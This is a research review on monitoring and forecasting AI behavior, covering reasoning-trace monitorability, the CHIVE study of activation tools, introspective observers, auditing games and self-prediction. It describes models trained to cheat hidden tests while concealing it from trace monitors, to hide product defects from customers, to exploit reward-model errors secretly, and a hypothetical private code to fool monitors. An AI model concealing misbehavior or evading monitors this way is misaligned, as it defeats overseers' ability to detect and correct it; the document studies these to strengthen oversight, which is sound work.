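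AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI systems was likely to change, and concluded that its foundations would probably erode without intervention. The December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

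### Training traces to be informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers can reverse some of this decline by rewarding traces that carry information about the output. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor makes a correct prediction might teach it to suit that particular monitor, and earlier attempts to do this brought only small and inconsistent gains. Their method uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behavior. It has the model respond to the same prompt several times, and gives each trace the reward

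r = (1/L) · [log P(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(o | x, zₖ))]

where x is the prompt, z is the trace, o is the output that followed it, L is the number of tokens in that output, and z₁ to zₙ are all the traces sampled for the prompt, including z.

Suppose there are two traces, and the first output has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% after the other. The average is 50%, so the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the output were equally likely after either trace, the term would be zero, because knowing which trace the model wrote would not help predict the output.

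This reward alone would let a model develop a private code. For example, it could write "blue" before cheating and "green" before working honestly, which would earn a high reward but mean nothing to a reader. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so training concentrates on the rest.

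In one experiment, they started with a small Qwen model that had learned to write programs that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor reading its traces. The table shows the effects of their training and of two alternatives.

| Training | Programs that cheat | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms on other programs | Programs that really work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
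| None | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 26.5% |
| Full method without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |

Even with the full method, the monitor missed most of the remaining cheats. But cheating became so much rarer that undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Longer traces can't explain much of this drop, because rewarding length produced traces about as long but had far less effect.

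A second test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hide product defects from customers. Its training documents had also said that a monitor would read its reasoning and that the model faced shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. Before the new training, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of the runs that involved one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. Afterward, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of runs, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The original gpt-oss-120b had denied defects in under 1% of runs, so the new training reversed much of the increase in denials, but not all of it.

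A third test closely resembles forecasting. Anwar and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded, and trained it separately on three sets of harmful requests. A reader model, Qwen3.5-35B, was then given a request and the beginning of a trace, and predicted whether the answer would be safe. A probe made the same prediction from the DeepSeek model's activations. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe answers and the accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing scores 50%.

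| Requests | Reader, before | Reader, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The gains are moderate but consistent. They look less impressive on F1, a stricter measure that combines the share of unsafe answers the reader finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. On StrongREJECT, the reader's F1 for unsafe answers fell from 57.7 to 53.9, probably at least partly because unsafe answers had become rarer, which makes a high F1 harder to achieve.

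A model could easily earn the reward by copying the answer into its trace. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they detected, the scores hardly changed. Other results are weaker. When they trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces and then applied their method, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions but only 24% on competition math. Rewarding length alone was competitive in that setting. The share of traces containing a passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 15% to 18% on ethical judgments and from 42% to at most 46% on science questions, and both increases could be due to chance.

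The training also changes the behavior being forecast. In the programming test, the model became easier to monitor mostly because it switched to honest solutions it could already write, and only partly because it disclosed its cheating. That is good for safety, but traces and behavior rates collected before the training no longer describe the model. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. The method hasn't been extended to agents that take many steps, for which sampling and scoring alternatives takes much more compute. It also doesn't directly make traces more readable, so phrases like "disclaimer illusions" might remain.

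*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to stop its internal computation early when the next token is easy to predict. With less computation available inside its layers, the model should have to write down more of its reasoning.

### What outsiders receive

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read its full trace. Outsiders often get much less from closed models, such as the summaries that Codex returns. Schoen could read raw traces because Apollo works closely with OpenAI, and Techno 之王 describes this access as rare. Most of what people know about the strongest models' traces therefore comes from their developers and a few invited evaluators.

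A summary might be enough for some forecasts, since the short explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiments helped forecasters more than the full traces did. But the researchers had asked for explanations that identified the important features, and a summary of the reasoning may not identify them. The summarizer also has to turn strange phrases into ordinary English, and a reader can't tell where the summarizer has guessed. A forecaster with only a summary also can't cut the trace off partway and have the model continue from there, as Kortukov and colleagues did to get the data for their probes.

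Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much predictive value reasoning traces lose when they are summarized. A developer could measure this by giving some forecasters the full traces and others summaries of the same runs, then comparing their scores. It could also plant hints in prompts and count how often the summaries keep the traces' mentions of them. If traces mention an influential hint 60% of the time and summaries keep 80% of those mentions, a reader of the summaries will learn about the hint in only 48% of cases. Summaries can't restore what the traces left out, so the developer would need to measure omissions at both stages.

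## Studies that compare artifacts on the same questions

*Would this change your answer?* tested three tools that read a model's activations and found that none helped a forecaster who already had the transcript. Other studies found that similar tools help a great deal, but those studies addressed different questions, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

### How CHIVE turns behavior into questions

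The questions come from an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which has four steps:

1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts are real user messages from WildChat.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behavior, and this question stays fixed from then on.
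3. An agent edits the prompt to find out what causes the behavior, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit the target model gives 30 new answers, and another model applies the fixed question to each one.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs (87%). When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. Adding a comment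 that explained the parameters lowered the rate only from 87% to 73%. Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

The pipeline turns each investigation into as many as four claims, for example that renaming the parameters would change the mistake's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. The researchers discard the claims in between. The false claims concern edits that the agent had picked as promising enough to test, so they aren't obviously wrong.

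The researchers then dropped claims with a vague cause, claims that failed to reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. That left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma. All the labels come from running the model, so nobody has to decide whether an explanation is correct.

### No uplift from three tools

The baseline forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript, the definition of the behavior, its original rate and a description of the edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other forecasters received the same material and could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. They could use these tools to read activations but not to change the activations or the prompt, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

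The table gives AUROC for the claims about Gemma, including repeats with forecasters from two other companies.

| Forecaster | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

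No tool improved any forecaster's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The repeats matter because Claude models helped build the questions, which could have given a Claude forecaster an unfair advantage when it had only the transcript.

The tools never helped, although the researchers tried hard to get them to work. When they allowed between two and ten calls per claim and between 16 and 64 token positions per call, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They rewrote the forecaster's instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimize the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. They also repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the target and with all 4,433 Gemma claims.

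They also repeated it with Qwen3-8B's reasoning switched on, which added a reasoning trace to the transcript. The baseline rose from 0.81 to 0.87, plausibly because of the trace. The increase doesn't cleanly measure how much the trace helped, because the model behaved differently when it reasoned and the pipeline therefore produced different questions.

Traces could still mislead a forecaster in these runs. One task was to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its trace mentioned the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. The prompt contained no planted hint, so traces can omit influences such as list position outside artificial tests too.

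### Why the tools did not help

The forecasters did use the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly toward predicting that the edit wouldn't matter. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the effects roughly canceled out.

In one success, a user had pasted in the output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. Gemma wrongly explained an odd piece of notation as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. Opus had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same explanation if it saw the notation alone. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned compiler optimization throughout but never mentioned decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorized the association. Opus raised its estimate from 25% to 72%, and Gemma did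 give the same explanation.

In one failure, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch without being told which streamer. It filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one. Opus had been leaning toward the correct answer but wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

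More generally, the tools describe what is present in the activations, whereas the questions are about causes. The outputs almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behavior, but a forecaster could usually see both in the transcript. For just 3 of 479 true claims, a judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only forecast improved AUROC by 0.001.

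People who use these tools often defend them as a source of ideas to test by other means. The researchers checked this against four case studies published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behavior, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. These causes were therefore not hard to guess from a description of the behavior, though the tools could still be useful for suggesting ideas, since someone has to notice the behavior first.

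The study has limits, which the paper discusses at length. The test stands in for cases where nobody can run the edited prompt. The behaviors are mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, and a more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation in the activations. The 30% minimum excludes rare behaviors, which safety forecasters most need help predicting. Nobody knows the best score a forecaster could reach without running the edited prompt.

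Even so, the researchers apply the result to their own company. In a summary on Anthropic's blog, they note that most case studies in system cards don't compare a tool's findings with what a reader would have concluded from the transcript. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

### Forecasting an answer that does not exist yet

An appendix to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a test in which activations were clearly better than text for predicting a model's answers. Forecasters saw only a prompt, such as a request for a dad joke, and chose among descriptions of how Qwen3.6-27B would answer, such as opening with a greeting or going straight to the joke. The table gives the share of the 489 questions that each forecaster got right, along with results for some of the categories.

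| Forecaster | All questions | Topic | Opening words | Specific example named | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 71% | 78% | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Trained observer | 63% | 70% | 63% | 60% | 59% |
| Target model, asked directly | 58% | 68% | 56% | 62% | 39% |
| Target model, reading the prompt as quoted text | 50% | 62% | 57% | 39% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3, an outside model, reading text | 48% | 62% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
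| Another model trained on the target's behavior | 43% | 57% | 47% | 31% | 45% |

The activation oracle beat GLM-5.3 by 23 points overall and by 36 points at predicting which example the answer would name. The larger gap on examples makes sense because a prompt largely determines the answer's topic, so any good reader can predict it. Many examples would fit equally well, though, and predicting which one this model tends to name requires information about the model.

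Some of the 23 points come from the oracle's training rather than the activations. Predicting this model's answers made up 20% of the oracle's training data, and the test questions came from the same project as its training recipe. GLM-5.3 had no such training. A fairer comparison is between the two rows for the untrained target model. It scored 58% when the question came directly after the prompt, in its own conversation, and 50% when it was given the same prompt as quoted text. The weights and words were the same in both cases, so those 8 points must come from how the model processes a prompt it is about to answer.

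*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* mainly tests an observer, a new role added to the target model and trained to answer questions about what the assistant will do or has done. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to the activations from the conversation. Its average AUROC across five tests was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3 reading transcripts, 0.796 for the activation oracle, and 0.776 for the assistant when asked directly.

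Most of those questions concern something that has already happened, such as whether the assistant lied in its last message or whether the command it just proposed is a cheat. They measure monitoring, so a high score doesn't show that the observer could have predicted the lie. When the observer reasoned before answering, its average fell to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. The test of cheating had only 40 items. All the transcripts came from one model with its reasoning switched off, so the results can't be used to compare the observer with reading the model's reasoning trace.

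Two of the tests involve a kind of forecast. In one, the question is whether the assistant's verdict on a moral dilemma would have been different if the user had not given an opinion, which is very close to a CHIVE question. On 400 of these transcripts, the activation oracle scored 0.638 and GLM-5.3, which reads the text, scored 0.697. The oracle was therefore worse than GLM-5.3 at predicting the effect of an edit, even though it did so well at predicting the next answer.

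### Auditing games

Researchers have also tested activation tools in auditing games, in which auditors try to discover a behavior that somebody has trained into a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One was marking down answers that recommended seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors and hide that it was doing so, and it then exploited the other five as well.

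Four teams investigated without knowing any of this.

| Team's access | Outcome | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Found the objective with a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| Weights and training data | Found it with sparse autoencoders and prompting | 31 |
| Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found it with prompting and keyword searches | 10 |
| Queries through an API only | Did not find it | over 70 |

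The fastest team's time of 90 minutes is impressive, but the third team succeeded without sparse autoencoders, and in practice that team queried the model without using its weights. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the training data by meaning could have replaced the fastest team's method, although they also found uses of sparse autoencoders that beat such a search. Access to the training data, which developers of the strongest models don't disclose, separated the teams that succeeded from those that failed. The comparison can't settle much more than that, because it had only four teams and they differed in size and background. The training data was also unusually revealing, because the invented documents stated the errors outright.

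In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with Claude Haiku 4.5, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in some runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run, the investigator made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right.

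With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It had a helper model write many varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. A similar tool reached 51.6% by writing the start of the target's replies, which Anthropic's newest models don't support.

The effect of tools that read or alter activations depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools helped most on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. On these models, five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. One of the five, which steered the model toward honesty, was 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models that had learned from example conversations,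 the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by almost 4 points.

Tools sometimes helped a lot on a particular model. One model's answers were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with either of the two tools that generate prompts. Tools could also hinder the investigator. For example, steering models toward honesty produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

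The standard objection to these games is that planted behaviors are unusually easy to detect. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated text, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit. *Would this change your answer?* notes that searching the activations for a concept absent from the context often works on such models. That strategy would fail on Gemma's mistake about the random numbers, because "max" and "min" were in the prompt.

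### What explains the disagreement

The table collects the main comparisons.

| Study | Artifact or tool | Question | Baseline | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Would this change your answer?* | Activations, read with three tools | Would this edit change the behavior? | Opus 4.8 with transcript, AUROC 0.814 | None (−0.002 to −0.006) |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Activations, read with an oracle | What will the answer be like? | GLM-5.3 with prompt, 48% correct | +23 points |
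| Same | Activations, read with an oracle | Mostly, did the model misbehave? | GLM-5.3 with transcript, AUROC 0.828 | −0.032 |
| Same | Observer sharing the target's weights | Mostly, did the model misbehave? | GLM-5.3 with transcript, AUROC 0.828 | +0.079 |
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | What is the hidden objective? | API only, failed | All three teams succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, easiest models | Activations, read or altered with five tools | What is the hidden behavior? | Chat only, 40.2% | +6.7 points |
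| Same, stronger secrecy training | Activations, read or altered with five tools | What is the hidden behavior? | Chat only | −3.5 to −3.8 points |

The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain this: their questions, whether the transcript already contained the answer, whether the behavior was natural or planted, and whether the tool was trained for the task.

The best-supported explanation for the studies' different results is that **they asked different questions**. Activations at the end of a prompt contain a lot of information about the coming answer, so a tool that describes them can help predict its content. Predicting the effect of an edit requires comparing the model's actual activations with those it would have had after the edit. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the same oracle, used on the same target model, did well on questions about content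 and badly on questions about an edit.

Those two tests also differed in **what the transcript contained**, which matters because a forecaster who sees only the prompt has more to gain from any extra information. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though. In the CHIVE study, the baseline forecaster had an AUROC of 0.78 on the 933 reasoning-model claims it had been unsure about. That left room for improvement, but the tools still didn't help.

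**Planted behavior** probably explains some of the easy successes in auditing games, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for uplift. Activations also helped to predict the ordinary answers of Qwen3.6-27B, in which nobody had planted anything, and on many of the altered models in *AuditBench*, the tools made no difference or made results worse.

**Training for the task** is the hardest to assess. The tools in the CHIVE study were not trained on questions about edits. The researchers trained more oracles for Qwen3-8B and saw no improvement, but the training data was not aimed at their test. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, training an oracle on the observer's data instead of the usual mix raised its AUROC for detecting cheating from 0.808 to 0.950 but lowered its average over the five tests from 0.849 to 0.817. Training data that improves results on one kind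 of question can therefore worsen them on another.

Two experiments would help settle this. One would train an activation oracle on thousands of CHIVE claims and test whether it then outperforms the transcript. The other would give a reader of text as much practice predicting Qwen3.6-27B's answers as the oracle had. He and Jiralerspong found that another model's activations predicted a target model's answers almost as well as the target's own activations did, which suggests that a trained reader might close much of the 23-point gap.

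### Training a model to predict itself

A developer could also train the target model to make the forecasts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) shows how much room models have to improve at predicting their own behavior. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a math problem. When a short misleading statement was added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the statement would change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code would call certain built-in functions, but the code called them in one of five samples.

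Zeng and colleagues score such predictions against a simple rule that uses only the model's overall rates. A model that does no better than the rule gets a skill of zero. Current models scored above zero but far below the maximum, and more capable models were not consistently better. Reinforcement learning raised the average skill of models from three open families.

*Would this change your answer?* reports similar gains from training on CHIVE claims. It trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 claims each about their own behavior. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts but had no training on either model. On the unfiltered claims, they beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033.

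The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether its verdict on a moral dilemma would change without the user's stated opinion. Before training, it answered yes every time. Afterward, it recognized 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and wrongly answered yes in 9% of the others. Opus recognized 67% and wrongly answered yes in 12%. The larger trained model answered yes far too rarely, and even after training it recognized only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered.

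Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak forecasters, but they were confident, specific, and often wrong, so they misled strong forecasters.

All such training risks changing the behavior the model is learning to predict. After the observer training, only 70% of the training answers about what the assistant would do still matched what the retrained assistant did. In CHIVE, a partial remedy was to penalize Qwen3-8B for departing from its original outputs on ordinary chat. This left its behavior almost unchanged, and its forecasts were about as good as without the penalty.

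### Privileged access

The usual test for privileged access, which Binder and colleagues introduced in 2024, is to train a target model and a different model on the same records of the target's behavior. If the target predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, it must be using something that isn't in the records.

Binder and colleagues found that models have an advantage in predicting their own responses to hypothetical prompts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts later researchers' objection that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and every model resembles itself most. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that for real introspection, a model would need privileged access and would also have to be monitoring its own processing instead of recalling a stored fact about itself. A forecaster can ignore the second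 condition because an accurate report is useful however the model arrives at it.

CHIVE trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about themselves and on the same number about each other. Whichever model the claims were about, that model did no better than the other one.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found an advantage with the same two models on the narrower task of predicting the effect of removing a hint. They also trained several models to describe what directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent. A judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B's 70.3. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same task, which fits the objection about resemblance. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a better translation of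 the activations into its format. Some of the apparent self-knowledge may therefore come only from receiving activations in a familiar form.

The CHIVE researchers aren't sure why their result differs. Privileged access may be a fragile effect, or a model may need to learn the target's general habits before private information can add anything. In the second case, 23,944 claims may have been too few to teach those habits because the questions were so varied.

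*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* seems to provide much stronger evidence of privileged access. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, averaged 0.684 and 0.647. (An appendix lists at most 0.663 for Inkling-Small.) The paper concludes that access to the target's internals improves oversight.

There are good reasons to doubt that a lack of access explains these two scores. GLM-5.3 also had no access, and it wasn't trained on the target, yet it scored 0.828. The gap is widest where access should matter least. In that test, the models judge whether the assistant lied when it claimed, for example, to be human or to have run code, which a careful reader can usually tell from the transcript. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995, while the two trained outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63 across training runs, not far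 above guessing. On another test, Inkling-Small failed the paper's own check on every reversed question because it gave too little probability to the permitted answers. The two models seem to have learned the answer format or the task badly. The experiment also ran in only one direction, so it can't rule out that Qwen3.6-27B is better at learning this task, whichever model the questions are about.

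Most of the other evidence points to a small effect or none. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves after training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict that of other models. Mayne and colleagues found a slight advantage for a model's own explanations. The reasoning trace can't be the only source of this advantage, because it also held for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one. Blandfort and Pawar argue that the measured behavior of other models is a harder baseline to beat than a second model trained on limited data. In their tests, self-reports did far worse than that harder baseline. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the results as mixed.

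If privileged access is small, outsiders lose little by not having the model's own view of itself, provided that they have enough records of what it does. As an example of the cost, producing CHIVE's training investigations for Qwen3-8B took about $26,000 in API charges, not counting the computing needed to run the model. A developer could produce such a set for a closed model and publish it without releasing the weights or any activations.
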